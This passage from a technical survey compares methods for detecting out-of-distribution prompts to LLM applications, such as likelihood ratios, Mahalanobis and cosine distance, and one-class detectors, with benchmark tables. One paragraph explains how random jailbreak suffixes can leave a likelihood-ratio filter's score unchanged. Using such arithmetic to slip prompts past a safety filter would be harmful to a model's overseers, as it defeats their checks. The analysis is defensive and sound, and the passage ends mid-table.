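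A model trained on scrambled sentences is an odd stand-in for unexpected prompts, since hardly any user writes scrambled sentences. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Textual Out-of-Domain Detection without In-Domain Labels*, replaced it with GPT-2 as released, without any fine-tuning, and found that this worked better than the noise-trained background models. They also tested a version that divides each log-likelihood by the number of tokens:

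*S*_norm(*x*) = [log *p*_base(*x*) − log *p*_ft(*x*)] / *T*

Dividing by length changes the scores in the shop example from −10 and +1 to −1.0 and +0.2. It never changes the sign of a score, but it can change which of two prompts scores higher.

The ratio was still not the best method with GPT-2. Jin and colleagues did better by training an encoder, without labels, to cluster the expected texts, and then estimating how densely those texts fill each part of the embedding space. Three years later, Zhang and colleagues argued that the ratio was a sound method that had fallen short because GPT-2 was too small.

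### Results with larger models

For the far-OOD test, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 and Mistral models on newsgroup posts and used several other datasets as unexpected text. These are the AUROC figures for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2:

| Unexpected text, against 20 Newsgroups | Likelihood alone | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film-review sentences | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| RTE, short passages from a reasoning test | 0.063 | 1.000 |
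| News stories | 0.014 | 1.000 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |

The AUROC of 0.008 is far worse than chance because the newsgroup posts are longer than the film reviews, which lowers the posts' total log-likelihoods. Reversing the score would give 0.992, but someone building a detector can't know in advance whether unexpected prompts will be longer or shorter than expected ones.

Length may also have helped the ratio here, because a long expected post accumulates a large negative score, while a short film-review sentence stays near zero regardless of topic. The ratio also separated the IMDB reviews almost perfectly, and that result is better evidence because the plain likelihood's 0.755 suggests that length doesn't distinguish those reviews in the same way. But the frozen RoBERTa that Uppaal and colleagues tested was already nearly perfect on both datasets, so a developer who only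 needs to catch text from another domain gains little from fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model.

The near-OOD tests leave more room for improvement. Zhang and colleagues reran the older methods on the same splits of the data, so the columns of this table are comparable:

| Method | Uses intent labels | ROSTD | SNIPS | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone, Llama-2 7B | No | 0.960 | 0.912 | 0.821 |
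| Gangal and colleagues | No | 0.981 | 0.955 | 0.883 |
| Jin and colleagues | No | 0.990 | 0.963 | 0.902 |
| Ratio, Mistral 7B | No | 0.992 | 0.987 | 0.913 |
| Ratio, Llama-2 7B | No | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.917 |
| Ratio, Llama-2 13B | No | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.915 |
| Mahalanobis distance in a fine-tuned encoder | Yes | 0.998 | 0.978 | 0.982 |

On all three datasets, the ratio beat the other methods that work without labels, although its lead over Jin and colleagues' method on ROSTD was only 0.004. Its gain over plain likelihood was largest on CLINC150, at nearly 0.10.

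It's less clear that model size is the reason. The table has no row for the ratio with GPT-2, so we can't separate the effect of a bigger model from that of a different recipe, and going from 7 to 13 billion parameters made no consistent difference. It's also unclear which model the plain likelihood comes from. Its formula uses the symbol for the base model, which would mean it never used the reference set. But its 0.960 on ROSTD is close to the 0.954 that Gangal and colleagues got from a model trained on the expected requests, so the symbol may be a mistake.

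On CLINC150, the method with labels does much better than the ratio, scoring 0.982 against 0.917. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the labels carry much more information there because CLINC150 has 150 intents, compared with 13 in ROSTD and the 5 that they kept in SNIPS. The gap also matters at a working threshold, since the ratio's FPR95 was 38%, against 9% for the method with labels. Whichever class counts as positive, an error rate of more than a third on the other class would be hard to tolerate in an application.

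The ratio doesn't require labels, which a builder may not have. The shop can fine-tune on a few thousand past questions without first sorting them into refunds, deliveries and broken lids.

### Spam, and text that isn't ordinary language

Spam filtering has the same structure as the prompt problem if the filter is trained only on legitimate messages. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on the legitimate messages in four spam collections and treated spam as out of distribution. In a second version, they fine-tuned the proxy on examples of spam, so that the ratio compared a model of spam with a model of legitimate mail. The table gives AUROC for the 7B model and, for comparison, for a support vector machine (SVM), an older type of classifier, trained on both classes.

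| Collection | Likelihood alone | Ratio, no spam examples | Ratio, proxy tuned on spam | SVM trained on spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS messages | 0.960 | 0.866 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| SpamAssassin emails | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.998 | 0.990 |
| Enron emails | 0.721 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Ling emails | 0.552 | 0.967 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

Without spam examples, the ratio is far better than plain likelihood on Enron and Ling but clearly worse on SMS. On SpamAssassin the two have nearly the same AUROC, but plain likelihood has the lower FPR95 (10% against 30%). With the larger Llama-2, the ratio did even worse on SMS, with an AUROC of 0.810.

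Zhang and colleagues attribute the exceptions to the assumption that unexpected text is normal language, which is why the base model can stand in for it. SMS spam often contains deliberate misspellings meant to get past filters, and the SpamAssassin emails include technical headers. If both models assign a garbled word a log-probability of −12 nats, the word stands out in the log-likelihood, where it contributes −12, but adds nothing to the log-ratio. The paper doesn't test this explanation, for example by correcting the spelling and scoring the messages again, but the explanation follows directly from the arithmetic.

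The same arithmetic applies to the gibberish suffixes that some jailbreaks rely on. Suppose an attacker takes an ordinary question about a frying pan, which scores −10, and appends 20 random tokens that both models find equally improbable. The total likelihood falls sharply, but the ratio stays at −10, so the prompt looks as expected as it did before. In practice, fine-tuning would probably change the probabilities of random tokens, so the score would move somewhat, up or down. A builder who uses the ratio still has good reason to check perplexity too.

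When spam examples are available, the SVM scores within 0.01 of the ratio on every collection and slightly higher on Ling. The ratio requires two fine-tuned language models, which is a lot of compute for a gain of at most 0.01.

### Questions, answers and what the model was trained on

Many developers already have a base model and a specialised version of it. Zhang and colleagues present this as an advantage of their method, because such a pair can serve as a detector without further training. They tested it on chat models specialised in mathematics (MetaMath), law (law-chat) and medicine (medicine-chat). The expected questions came from test sets in each model's field. The unexpected ones came from SQuAD 2.0 and BoolQ, which cover general knowledge, and PIQA, which covers everyday physical tasks.

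The direct approach, computing the ratio on the question alone, did worse than chance in 10 of the 18 combinations of model and datasets, and in some it was wrong almost every time. The paper therefore also has the specialised model answer each question, and computes the ratio on the answer alone, on the question and answer together, or on the answer given the question. A specialised model should give sensible answers in its own field and strange ones outside it. For example, when asked who offered Isaac his daughter, MetaMath repeatedly answered that Isaac's daughter is a person who is not Isaac's mother.

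These are some of the AUROC figures for the 7B models:

| Expected → unexpected questions | Question | Answer | Question and answer | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics → BoolQ | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| School mathematics → PIQA | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Law → BoolQ | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Law → PIQA | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Medicine → BoolQ | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.35 |

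In Zhang and colleagues' results, scoring the answer alone avoids the worst failures, which is a weaker finding than their conclusion that it is consistently the best choice. Its lowest AUROC in the 18 combinations was 0.496, while each of the other scores fell below 0.25 in at least one. But it had the highest AUROC only for the law model. For mathematics, a score that includes the question did better in every case, and for medicine the question alone was best. The AUROC of the answer given the question ranged from nearly perfect on one mathematics test to nearly 0 on one law test, so a builder who picked that score after a good result in one field could end up with a detector that ranks prompts backwards in another.

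The paper attributes the failure on questions to their being short and uninformative. That would explain an AUROC near 0.5, but the scores are wrong 95% of the time, so something must be pushing them in the wrong direction.

One possible explanation is that developers often train chat models by computing the loss only on the answers, so the model learns to respond to questions and not to produce them. If MetaMath's developers did this, training never adjusted the model's probability for a question to fit mathematical questions. That probability would have changed only as a side effect of learning to write solutions, and could have risen or fallen. The fine-tuned model would then not approximate *p*_in for questions, and the Neyman–Pearson argument would not apply to the result. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether any of the three models was trained on question tokens, so this remains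 a guess. It also doesn't explain by itself why the question alone scored above 0.92 against PIQA for all three models.

A model that the kitchenware shop fine-tuned to write replies may be a poor model of its customers' questions, even if it models the shop's replies well. A builder should check for this before reusing an existing assistant as a detector. Fine-tuning a separate copy on the text of the customers' prompts avoids the problem. It also lets the application check whether a prompt is in scope before generating a reply. Judging by the reply could mislead the detector, since the assistant might answer the hamster request with a polite apology and an offer to help with an order, which is what a shop's assistant would normally write.

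### A rerun with Gemma-2

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists the ratio among current methods for language models. It also reports a separate study in which fine-tuning LLaMA models on in-distribution data improved detection. Shaheen and Mendelson tested the ratio more directly, as the baseline for their own detector, which uses internal features extracted from a model with a sparse autoencoder. They computed the ratio with Gemma-2, a family of open models from Google, on most of the same datasets and with the same held-out SNIPS intents.

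| AUROC of the ratio | Llama-2 7B | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups → SST-2 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| ROSTD | 0.994 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| SNIPS | 0.993 | 0.975 | 0.980 |
| CLINC150 | 0.917 | 0.866 | 0.849 |
| AG News, four splits | not tested | 0.73 to 0.82 | 0.73 to 0.79 |

The far-OOD result held up, with an AUROC of at least 0.9945 on all four kinds of unexpected text. On the near-OOD datasets that both papers used, AUROC was always lower with Gemma-2, by as much as 0.07. The ratio was mediocre on AG News, a collection of news stories in four categories. Each split treated one category as expected and the other three as unexpected, and the new detector beat the ratio on all four splits with both sizes of Gemma-2.

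Differences in fine-tuning could explain much of the gap on the shared datasets. Shaheen and Mendelson don't describe how they fine-tuned the baseline. Too little training leaves the two models nearly identical, so every score is close to zero, and too much makes the fine-tuned model memorise its reference set. Researchers proposing a new detector also have less reason to tune the old one carefully. Model size doesn't explain the gap, since the 9B model did worse than the 2B model on ROSTD and CLINC150.

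AG News categories overlap, with some earnings reports labelled science and technology, and this limits how well any detector can perform. But the new detector reached between 0.88 and 0.98 with the 2B model on the same labels, so the overlap can't fully explain why the ratio stayed near 0.75.

A likelier cause is that fine-tuning first teaches a model the style shared by all four categories, which consist of short news stories written in much the same way. A model fine-tuned on business stories learns that style along with the subject matter, so it also assigns higher probability to sports stories. Suppose a business story of 40 tokens gains 1.0 nat per token from fine-tuning, and a sports story of 60 tokens gains 0.8, nearly all of it from style. The summed scores are −40 and −48, and the lower score makes the sports story look more like business news than the business story does. Dividing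 by length gives −1.0 and −0.8, which restores the right order, but the margin is small enough that ordinary variation between stories could easily exceed it. Sport, which has the most distinctive vocabulary of the four categories, was the easiest split for both models.

The same thing probably happens on CLINC150. Its 150 intents cover much of what people might ask a phone assistant to do, so a model fine-tuned on them learns what short spoken commands look like in general. Fine-tuning therefore raises the probability the model assigns to an unsupported command, such as "Create a contact labeled mom", almost as much as it does for a supported one.

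In terms of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the base model is the wrong proxy for these tests. It represents everything people write, and the ratio is good at separating the expected text from that. But the unexpected stories in AG News are also news, so a model of news in general would be a better proxy. Both models would then have learned the style, and subtracting one score from the other would leave only the subject. The choice of proxy can matter a lot. In the spam tests, tuning it on spam raised the SMS result from 0.866 to 1.000, though that proxy was trained on examples of exactly what it was meant to detect. The kitchenware shop could try something in between by fine-tuning the second model on customer-service messages to other kinds of business. A request about garden furniture would then no longer look expected just because it is polite and mentions a delivery date. Neither paper tests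 a proxy of this kind, and training one would require messages that resemble the shop's own in everything but topic.

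## Fine-tuning an encoder and measuring distance in its embeddings

On CLINC150, the likelihood ratio performed clearly worse than fine-tuning an encoder with intent labels and measuring Mahalanobis distance in its embeddings. Fine-tuning changes the embeddings, which makes some out-of-distribution prompts much easier to detect and others much harder.

### Three ways to adapt an encoder

Before 2023, the standard procedure was to fine-tune an encoder on the expected text and then build the detector on the result. Uppaal and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuning was necessary. They compared a frozen RoBERTa-base, which has about 125 million parameters, with three fine-tuned versions. They trained each of these for ten epochs (passes through the data) on labelled text, such as newsgroup posts marked with the name of their group.

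The most common version uses cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss. A small layer on top of the encoder turns each embedding into a probability for every class, and training minimises −log *p*(*y* | *x*), where *y* is the correct class for input *x*. This pushes the classes apart, but nothing in the loss rewards the encoder for keeping information that doesn't help distinguish them.

Task-adaptive pretraining adds a step before classification training. The encoder continues its original training, predicting hidden tokens, for three epochs on the task's own text. This step needs no labels and fits the encoder to the vocabulary and style of the expected text. Classification training then follows as before, so the embeddings again end up grouped by class.

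Supervised contrastive loss compares the embeddings directly. For a text *i* in a training batch, it is

*L*ᵢ = −(1/|*P*(*i*)|) Σ_{*p* ∈ *P*(*i*)} log [ exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*_p / τ) / Σ_{*a* ∈ *A*(*i*)} exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*_a / τ) ]

where the *z* are embeddings of length 1, *P*(*i*) contains the texts of the same class as *i*, and *A*(*i*) contains all the texts that the loss compares with *i*. The loss is small when a text is much closer to its own class than to the others. The temperature τ determines how much a given difference counts. Suppose a text has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with one text of its own class and 0.6 with one of another class. The fraction in the brackets is 0.88 if τ = 0.1 but only 0.57 if τ = 0.7. Uppaal and colleagues combined this loss with cross-entropy, so all three versions depend on class labels.

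The table shows the share of unexpected texts that each version missed at the threshold where 95% of expected texts pass. The first two rows use Mahalanobis distance, and the last uses distance to the nearest neighbour, which worked better within the news dataset.

| Expected → unexpected text | Frozen | Cross-entropy | Continued pretraining | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups → RTE | 0% | 28.5% | 35.2% | 24.8% |
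| IMDB film reviews → SST-2 | 0.4% | 61.8% | 68.3% | 80.0% |
| Some news categories → other categories of the same dataset | 84.5% | 48.9% | 51.3% | 46.5% |

The frozen encoder detected every RTE passage, while the best fine-tuned version missed about a quarter of them. Within the news dataset, the fine-tuned encoders did better, with AUROCs between 0.918 and 0.925, compared with 0.816 for the frozen encoder. Most of these results come from single runs, so the small differences between the three losses mean little, but the gap between frozen and fine-tuned is large in every row.

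### One cluster becomes many

The same change in the embeddings explains both results. In the frozen encoder, the mean embeddings of the twenty newsgroups were on average 1.5° apart, and a typical post was 4.3° from its own group's mean, so the groups overlapped almost completely in a single tight cluster. After ten epochs of cross-entropy training, that cluster had split into twenty widely separated ones, with the means 92° apart and a typical post 14° from its own group's mean.

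RTE passages don't belong to any newsgroup, and the frozen encoder places them outside the single cluster of newsgroup posts, which makes them easy to detect. The fine-tuned encoder places them according to the features that distinguish newsgroups, usually between the clusters they most resemble. On average, RTE passages were about 30° further from the nearest group mean than newsgroup posts. But the posts had become more spread out, and enough passages landed near a cluster that the detector missed more than a quarter of them.

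The film reviews show a more extreme case. IMDB and SST-2 both contain positive and negative opinions of films, and differ mainly in length and style. An encoder trained to classify sentiment on IMDB is likely to place a positive SST-2 sentence among the positive IMDB reviews, which is correct for classification. After ten epochs with the contrastive loss, the two class means were 168° apart, and a typical review was only 4° from the mean of its class. By then the embedding encoded little except sentiment, and the detector missed 80% of the SST-2 texts.

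In the news dataset, the frozen encoder put all the stories in one cluster. Stories from unexpected categories were only about 0.1° further from the nearest expected category than stories from expected categories were. One epoch of cross-entropy training increased this difference to about 12°. Training split the cluster, which opened gaps between the expected categories, and many of the unexpected categories fell into these gaps.

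Whether a new topic falls into a gap depends on what the labels distinguish. Suppose the kitchenware shop fine-tunes an encoder to separate questions about refunds, deliveries and damaged goods. A question about how to season a cast-iron pan fits none of these classes and may well land between them. "When will my garden bench arrive?" probably lands among the deliveries, because the encoder wasn't trained to distinguish a bench from a saucepan.

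Class clusters also limit the choice of *k* for the nearest-neighbour score. Uppaal and colleagues got the best results with *k* = 1, but accuracy stayed high until *k* reached the number of examples per class, about 400 to 600 for 20 Newsgroups. Beyond that point, the *k*-th neighbour of even an expected post is in another cluster. A builder who suspects errors in the reference set can therefore use a larger *k* if it stays well below the size of the smallest class.

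### How long to train

Most of the damage to far-OOD detection in the film-review test came after the first epoch. This table gives misses with Mahalanobis distance, along with the accuracy of the classifier on expected text:

| Test and loss | Misses, epoch 1 | Misses, epoch 10 | Accuracy, epoch 1 | Accuracy, epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups → RTE, cross-entropy | 22.1% | 28.5% | 79.1% | 85.8% |
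| 20 Newsgroups → RTE, continued pretraining | 23.9% | 35.2% | 80.7% | 86.1% |
| 20 Newsgroups → RTE, contrastive | 18.0% | 24.8% | 76.3% | 86.2% |
| IMDB → SST-2, cross-entropy | 25.4% | 61.8% | 93.8% | 93.9% |
| IMDB → SST-2, continued pretraining | 16.6% | 68.3% | 94.0% | 94.3% |
| IMDB → SST-2, contrastive | 38.1% | 80.0% | 92.8% | 93.8% |

Uppaal and colleagues recommend early stopping, which means ending training before the detector gets much worse. Stopping early loses little accuracy on the film reviews, where the extra nine epochs improved the classifier by at most one percentage point. The trade-off is larger on the newsgroups, where accuracy rose by 5 to 10 points over the same epochs.

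Early stopping does not preserve the frozen encoder's perfect detection of RTE passages. After one epoch, all three fine-tuned versions missed at least 18% of them. Within the news dataset, training time hardly affected the nearest-neighbour score. Its AUROC with cross-entropy rose to 0.927 after one epoch, peaked at 0.934 after three, and ended at 0.924, while the classifier's accuracy rose from 74.5% to 89.0%. Developers who expect mainly near-OOD prompts can therefore train until the classifier is accurate enough.

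One frozen encoder can't easily do both jobs. When Uppaal and colleagues trained only a classification layer on top of a frozen encoder, accuracy on 20 Newsgroups reached 61% after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after 10 epochs of full fine-tuning. A builder could instead run two encoders, a frozen one for text from other domains and a fine-tuned one for new topics, and flag a prompt if either score is too high. The paper doesn't test this combination, which would need stricter thresholds because the false alarms of both detectors would add up.

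### Why intent labels help

Two years earlier, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) had viewed fine-tuning much more favourably in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*. The two papers' findings are consistent once we account for the type of unexpected text, because Podolskiy and colleagues tested on requests to assistants, where the unexpected requests are near-OOD.

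They trained several models to classify intents and compared Mahalanobis distance with the classifier's confidence, which is the highest probability that it gives to any intent. These are averages over ten runs on CLINC150:

| Detector | AUROC | Expected requests flagged when it catches 95% of unexpected ones | Unexpected requests missed when 95% of expected ones pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, confidence | 0.915 | 31.7% | 43.9% |
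| BERT-base, Mahalanobis | 0.973 | 10.9% | 12.5% |
| RoBERTa, confidence | 0.971 | 11.6% | 12.5% |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | 0.984 | 6.8% | 7.3% |

A bag-of-words model counts which words occur and ignores their order. With intent labels, its AUROC was within 0.002 of what Zhang and colleagues got from the likelihood ratio with a 7-billion-parameter model and no labels.

Fine-tuning RoBERTa on the labels makes the arrangement of its embeddings unusually regular. The mean embeddings of the 150 intents are nearly at right angles to one another, with an average cosine similarity of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.08, and their lengths vary by little more than 1%. The embeddings of requests cluster tightly by intent, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to the mean of their own intent.

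An embedding has many more coordinates than there are intents, so the expected requests vary mostly within about 150 directions and hardly at all in the rest. Unexpected requests also vary in the remaining directions, where Mahalanobis distance greatly magnifies even a small departure.

Suppose refund requests have a mean embedding of (10, 0, 0) and delivery requests one of (0, 10, 0), with variances of 4, 4 and 0.04 around each mean. An untypical refund request at (6, 0, 0) is at a Euclidean distance of 4 from the refund mean. An unexpected prompt at (9, 0, 1) is only 1.4 away, so Euclidean distance ranks the two in the wrong order. The squared Mahalanobis distances are 4²/4 = 4 for the refund request and 1²/4 + 1²/0.04 = 25.25 for the unexpected prompt. Podolskiy and colleagues found that Euclidean distance performed far worse than every version of Mahalanobis distance they tried. They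 did not find the same pattern when they tested a frozen RoBERTa and an older kind of network trained on the same labels.

The labels are needed mainly for training the encoder. Podolskiy and colleagues also tested a version of the score that ignores intents and measures the distance from a single mean of all expected requests. It performed about as well as the version with one mean per intent, and it lost less accuracy when they reduced the training data.

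More intent labels don't always improve detection. On ROSTD, AUROC was 0.998 with the full set of intents and stayed the same when they were merged into three, probably because the dataset's unexpected requests are easier to recognise. Talur and colleagues found that extra intents can even make detection harder. With all 150 CLINC150 intents, expected and out-of-scope requests were on average 37% closer together than with fewer.

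The remaining errors are mostly requests that resemble a supported intent. CLINC150 supports sending a text message, and the detector accepted "read my friend's text message", which is out of scope. It also accepted a question about an actress's age, because the assistant supports questions about its own age. Other errors come from the dataset's labels, such as a request for today's weather forecast that is labeled out-of-scope although weather is a supported intent. On SNIPS, results depended heavily on which intents the experimenters removed. At the threshold that caught 95% of unexpected requests, the false alarm rate was 12.3%, with a standard deviation of 10.3. Results are likely to vary similarly between applications, depending on how closely the unsupported requests resemble the supported ones.

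### Larger models

RoBERTa is an encoder that reads a whole text at once. Most large language models are decoders, which predict the next token from the ones before it, and it wasn't obvious that their embeddings would work as well for this purpose. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) tested LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, using the embedding of the last token to represent the whole text.

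For far-OOD text, size made no difference. With film reviews or newsgroup posts as the expected text, every frozen model had an AUROC of at least 0.99 with either Mahalanobis or cosine distance. The near-OOD tests used the banking and travel intents of CLINC150. In each domain, half of the intents were expected and the other half unexpected. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the smallest model on the expected intents:

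| Model | Banking, Mahalanobis | Banking, cosine | Travel, Mahalanobis | Travel, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, frozen | 0.896 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.887 |
| 13B, frozen | 0.905 | 0.903 | 0.942 | 0.922 |
| 30B, frozen | 0.895 | 0.910 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| 65B, frozen | 0.951 | 0.956 | 0.959 | 0.976 |
| 7B, fine-tuned | 0.958 | 0.964 | 0.980 | 0.978 |

Among the frozen models, only the largest did well. With cosine distance and a threshold that let 95% of expected requests pass, it missed 20% of out-of-distribution requests for banking and 8% for travel, while the frozen 7B model missed 59% and 74%. Fine-tuning reduced the 7B model's misses to 15% and 5%. A builder with labels is therefore better off fine-tuning a small model than running a frozen one nine times its size.

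Liu and colleagues used *generative* fine-tuning, training the model to write the name of the correct class after the text and computing the loss only on that name, instead of adding a classification layer. On SST-2, detection suffered less as training went on than it did with ordinary classification training, and the expected classes formed clusters that stayed separate from the unexpected text. This would avoid the main drawback that Uppaal and colleagues found in RoBERTa, but the evidence comes from one dataset, and the generative method could also overfit after long training.

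Liu and colleagues conclude that cosine distance is the best choice. In the table, its lead over Mahalanobis distance is small, and in several cells it is slightly behind. The advantage is clear only when examples are scarce. These are the AUROC figures for the fine-tuned 7B model on banking requests:

| Examples per intent | Mahalanobis | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.905 |
| 5 | 0.863 | 0.962 |
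| 10 | 0.937 | 0.968 |
| All | 0.958 | 0.964 |

The 0.500 follows from the formula. With one example per intent, each intent's mean is that example, so every deviation from the mean is zero, and so are the covariance matrix and its pseudoinverse. Every prompt therefore gets a distance of 0, which makes the score useless. The comparison didn't include shrinkage, which made up for scarce examples in Talur and colleagues' experiments, so some of cosine distance's advantage may come from an avoidable weakness in the method it was compared with.

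Liu and colleagues attribute the success of cosine distance to the spread of LLaMA's embeddings. Two CLINC150 requests have an average cosine similarity of 0.47 in the 7B model and 0.999 in RoBERTa-large. All of RoBERTa-large's embeddings point in almost the same direction, so cosine distance differs very little between texts. The spread can't be the whole explanation, though, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and not on how far apart they are. In the same paper, cosine distance in a frozen RoBERTa-large had an AUROC of 0.998 with newsgroup posts as the expected text.

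The 7B LLaMA made finer distinctions than the smaller RoBERTa-large. With all the training data, the fine-tuned LLaMA reached 0.958 on banking requests with Mahalanobis distance, compared with 0.821 for a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large. When questions about a bank balance were expected, RoBERTa tended to accept "what are my bills this month", while LLaMA usually rejected such requests. LLaMA still accepted "what is the balance on my bills", which is very close to a supported question.

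### Recipes built for out-of-scope intents

The methods so far train a classifier and then apply a distance to its embeddings. More specialised methods tailor the embeddings or the decision rule to rejection from the start. KNNCL uses a contrastive loss guided by nearest neighbours to make each intent's cluster more compact. DA-ADB learns a separate boundary around each intent, so a varied intent can have a larger region than a narrow one.

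*DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps its encoders frozen while the classifier learns. Each request passes through two encoders. The Universal Sentence Encoder is a general-purpose model that produces 512 numbers. The other, TSDAE, produces 768 and is first adapted to the application's domain by training on unlabelled sentences with words removed. A separate small network reduces each embedding to 256 numbers, and the classifier takes the combined 512 as input. It has one output for each intent and one for out-of-scope requests.

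The extra output needs negative examples. Some are general-knowledge questions from SQuAD 2.0. Others are synthetic, made by mixing the representations of two requests with different intents:

*h*_OOS = θ *h*_β + (1 − θ) *h*_α

where θ is a random number between 0 and 1. The result is a point on the line between two intent clusters. This is the region where Uppaal and colleagues found that unfamiliar text tends to land, so the classifier learns to treat the gaps as out of scope. At the end, DROID accepts a request only if the probability of its most likely intent is at least 0.7, which means that the final score is the classifier's confidence and not a distance.

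The trainable part has 1,559,808 parameters, about 1% as many as RoBERTa-base. This count excludes the two frozen encoders, which must still process every request.

Rashwan and colleagues tested DROID with 25%, 50% and 75% of each dataset's intents treated as expected. They report F1, which combines the share of a class's requests that the system finds with the share of its decisions for that class that are correct. Each pair of averages below gives F1 for the expected intents first, then for unexpected requests. The last column shows results for an earlier classifier that used the same two kinds of negative examples with a single BERT encoder.

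| Dataset | DROID | DA-ADB | Earlier classifier with negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 93.7 / 95.9 | 84.5 / 89.8 | 80.8 / 84.7 |
| BANKING77, requests to a bank | 87.4 / 94.1 | 80.5 / 79.3 | 76.9 / 71.7 |
| StackOverflow, programming questions | 87.8 / 93.8 | 85.1 / 85.4 | 67.4 / 49.7 |

DROID scores highest in every comparison, but the size of its lead is uncertain. One baseline has identical results to two decimal places on CLINC150 and StackOverflow, which suggests a copying error. The test sets for BANKING77 and StackOverflow also include 1,200 out-of-scope queries from CLINC150. These are easier to tell from banking or programming questions than a held-out intent would be, and they make up about a third of the unexpected requests for BANKING77 when a quarter of its intents are expected. Since the paper reports F1 at one threshold and no AUROC, its figures can't be compared directly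 with those for Mahalanobis distance.

Most of the benefit seems to come from adapting the second encoder. With a quarter of the BANKING77 intents expected, F1 on those intents was 52.7 with the Universal Sentence Encoder alone, 65.6 with an unadapted second encoder, and 90.8 with one adapted on CLINC150 text. But Uppaal and colleagues found no clear gain from continued pretraining on the task's text. One possible reason is that they then fine-tuned the whole encoder on labels, which can undo the adaptation, whereas DROID freezes its encoder first.

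The result may also be due to similarities between the adaptation text and the unexpected test prompts. Rashwan and colleagues adapted the encoder once and reused it, although they drew a new selection of expected intents for each run. If they used all of CLINC150's training text, the encoder had already been trained on unlabelled requests of the kinds that later counted as unexpected. For BANKING77, the adapted encoder had also been exposed to the style of the 1,200 added queries. The kitchenware shop could adapt an encoder on its past prompts in the same way, but to measure how well the detector works, it would have to keep its unexpected test prompts out of the adaptation text.

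## Training a separate detector on expected prompts alone

Developers who have no intent labels and don't want to fine-tune a language model can run the reference set through the model and train a small detector on the resulting features. This one-class detector is trained without examples of prompts to reject, so it learns the region where the expected prompts lie and treats anything outside it as unexpected.

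Mahalanobis distance is a simple version of this, since it describes the whole reference set with means and a covariance matrix. The detectors in this section can learn more complicated shapes, and most also replace the raw embedding with features that make unusual prompts easier to separate from expected ones.

### Gaussian mixtures and one-class support vector machines

A Gaussian mixture describes the reference set as several overlapping clouds of points. Each cloud *c* has a mean *μ*_c, a covariance matrix Σ_c and a share π_c of the data, and together they give every point *z* a probability density:

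*p*(*z*) = Σ_c π_c *N*(*z*; *μ*_c, Σ_c)

Here *N* is the bell-shaped normal density, and the out-of-distribution (OOD) score is −log *p*(*z*). Suppose the expected prompts form two equal clusters on a line, centred at 0 and 10, each with variance 1. A prompt at 5 lies on the overall mean, so a detector that measures distance from that mean would not flag it. The mixture gives it a score of 13.4, compared with 1.6 for a prompt at 0.

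A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around most of the reference points without estimating a density. Its score, written so that higher means more unusual, is

*S*(*z*) = ρ − Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−γ‖*z* − *z*ᵢ‖²)

The exponential measures how similar the new point is to a reference point *z*ᵢ. With γ = 1, it is 0.78 at a distance of 0.5 and about 0.0001 at a distance of 3. Training sets the weights αᵢ and the offset ρ. The weights are zero for points well inside the boundary, and the offset puts the boundary at a score of zero.

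The builder also sets a parameter ν, which limits the share of reference points that fall outside the boundary. If ν = 0.05 and the kitchenware shop has 2,000 past questions, at most 100 of them can fall outside. This lets the SVM tolerate some mistakes in the reference set.

### Neighbourhood features in T3

T3, the safety filter by Ganguly and colleagues, applies these two methods to a small set of features that describe a prompt's surroundings. Three frozen embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2, each turn the prompt into a vector. For each model, T3 draws a ball around every reference prompt, just large enough to reach its *k*-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. It also draws a ball around the new prompt, which reaches the *k*-th nearest of the other prompts in the test batch. Four features follow:

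| Feature | Value for a new prompt |
|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if the prompt lies inside any reference prompt's ball, otherwise 0 |
| Density | Number of reference balls that contain the prompt, divided by *k* times the number of reference prompts |
| Recall | Share of reference prompts inside the new prompt's own ball |
| Coverage | 1 if that ball contains any reference prompt, otherwise 0 |

A reference ball is smaller where the expected prompts are closer together. If the shop's refund questions are all alike, their balls might have a radius of 0.2, while its more varied cooking questions have balls of radius 0.5. A new prompt 0.3 from the nearest refund question is then outside that question's ball, but one 0.3 from the nearest cooking question is inside. A plain nearest-neighbour method would give both prompts the same score.

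The features come from *Forte* (2024), a detector for images. In its analysis, the average cosine similarity approaches zero for both expected and unexpected points as the number of dimensions grows, while density and coverage still distinguish the two.

Three embedding models with four features each give twelve numbers per prompt. T3 splits the reference set in half to compute these numbers for expected prompts, then fits either a mixture model or a one-class SVM to them. The table compares both versions with the paper's own nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis baselines on some of its benchmarks. The first three benchmarks contain social-media posts and online comments, and the others contain harmful requests to a model.

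| Unexpected text | AUROC, T3 mixture | AUROC, T3 SVM | AUROC, nearest neighbour | AUROC, Mahalanobis | FPR95, T3 mixture | FPR95, T3 SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
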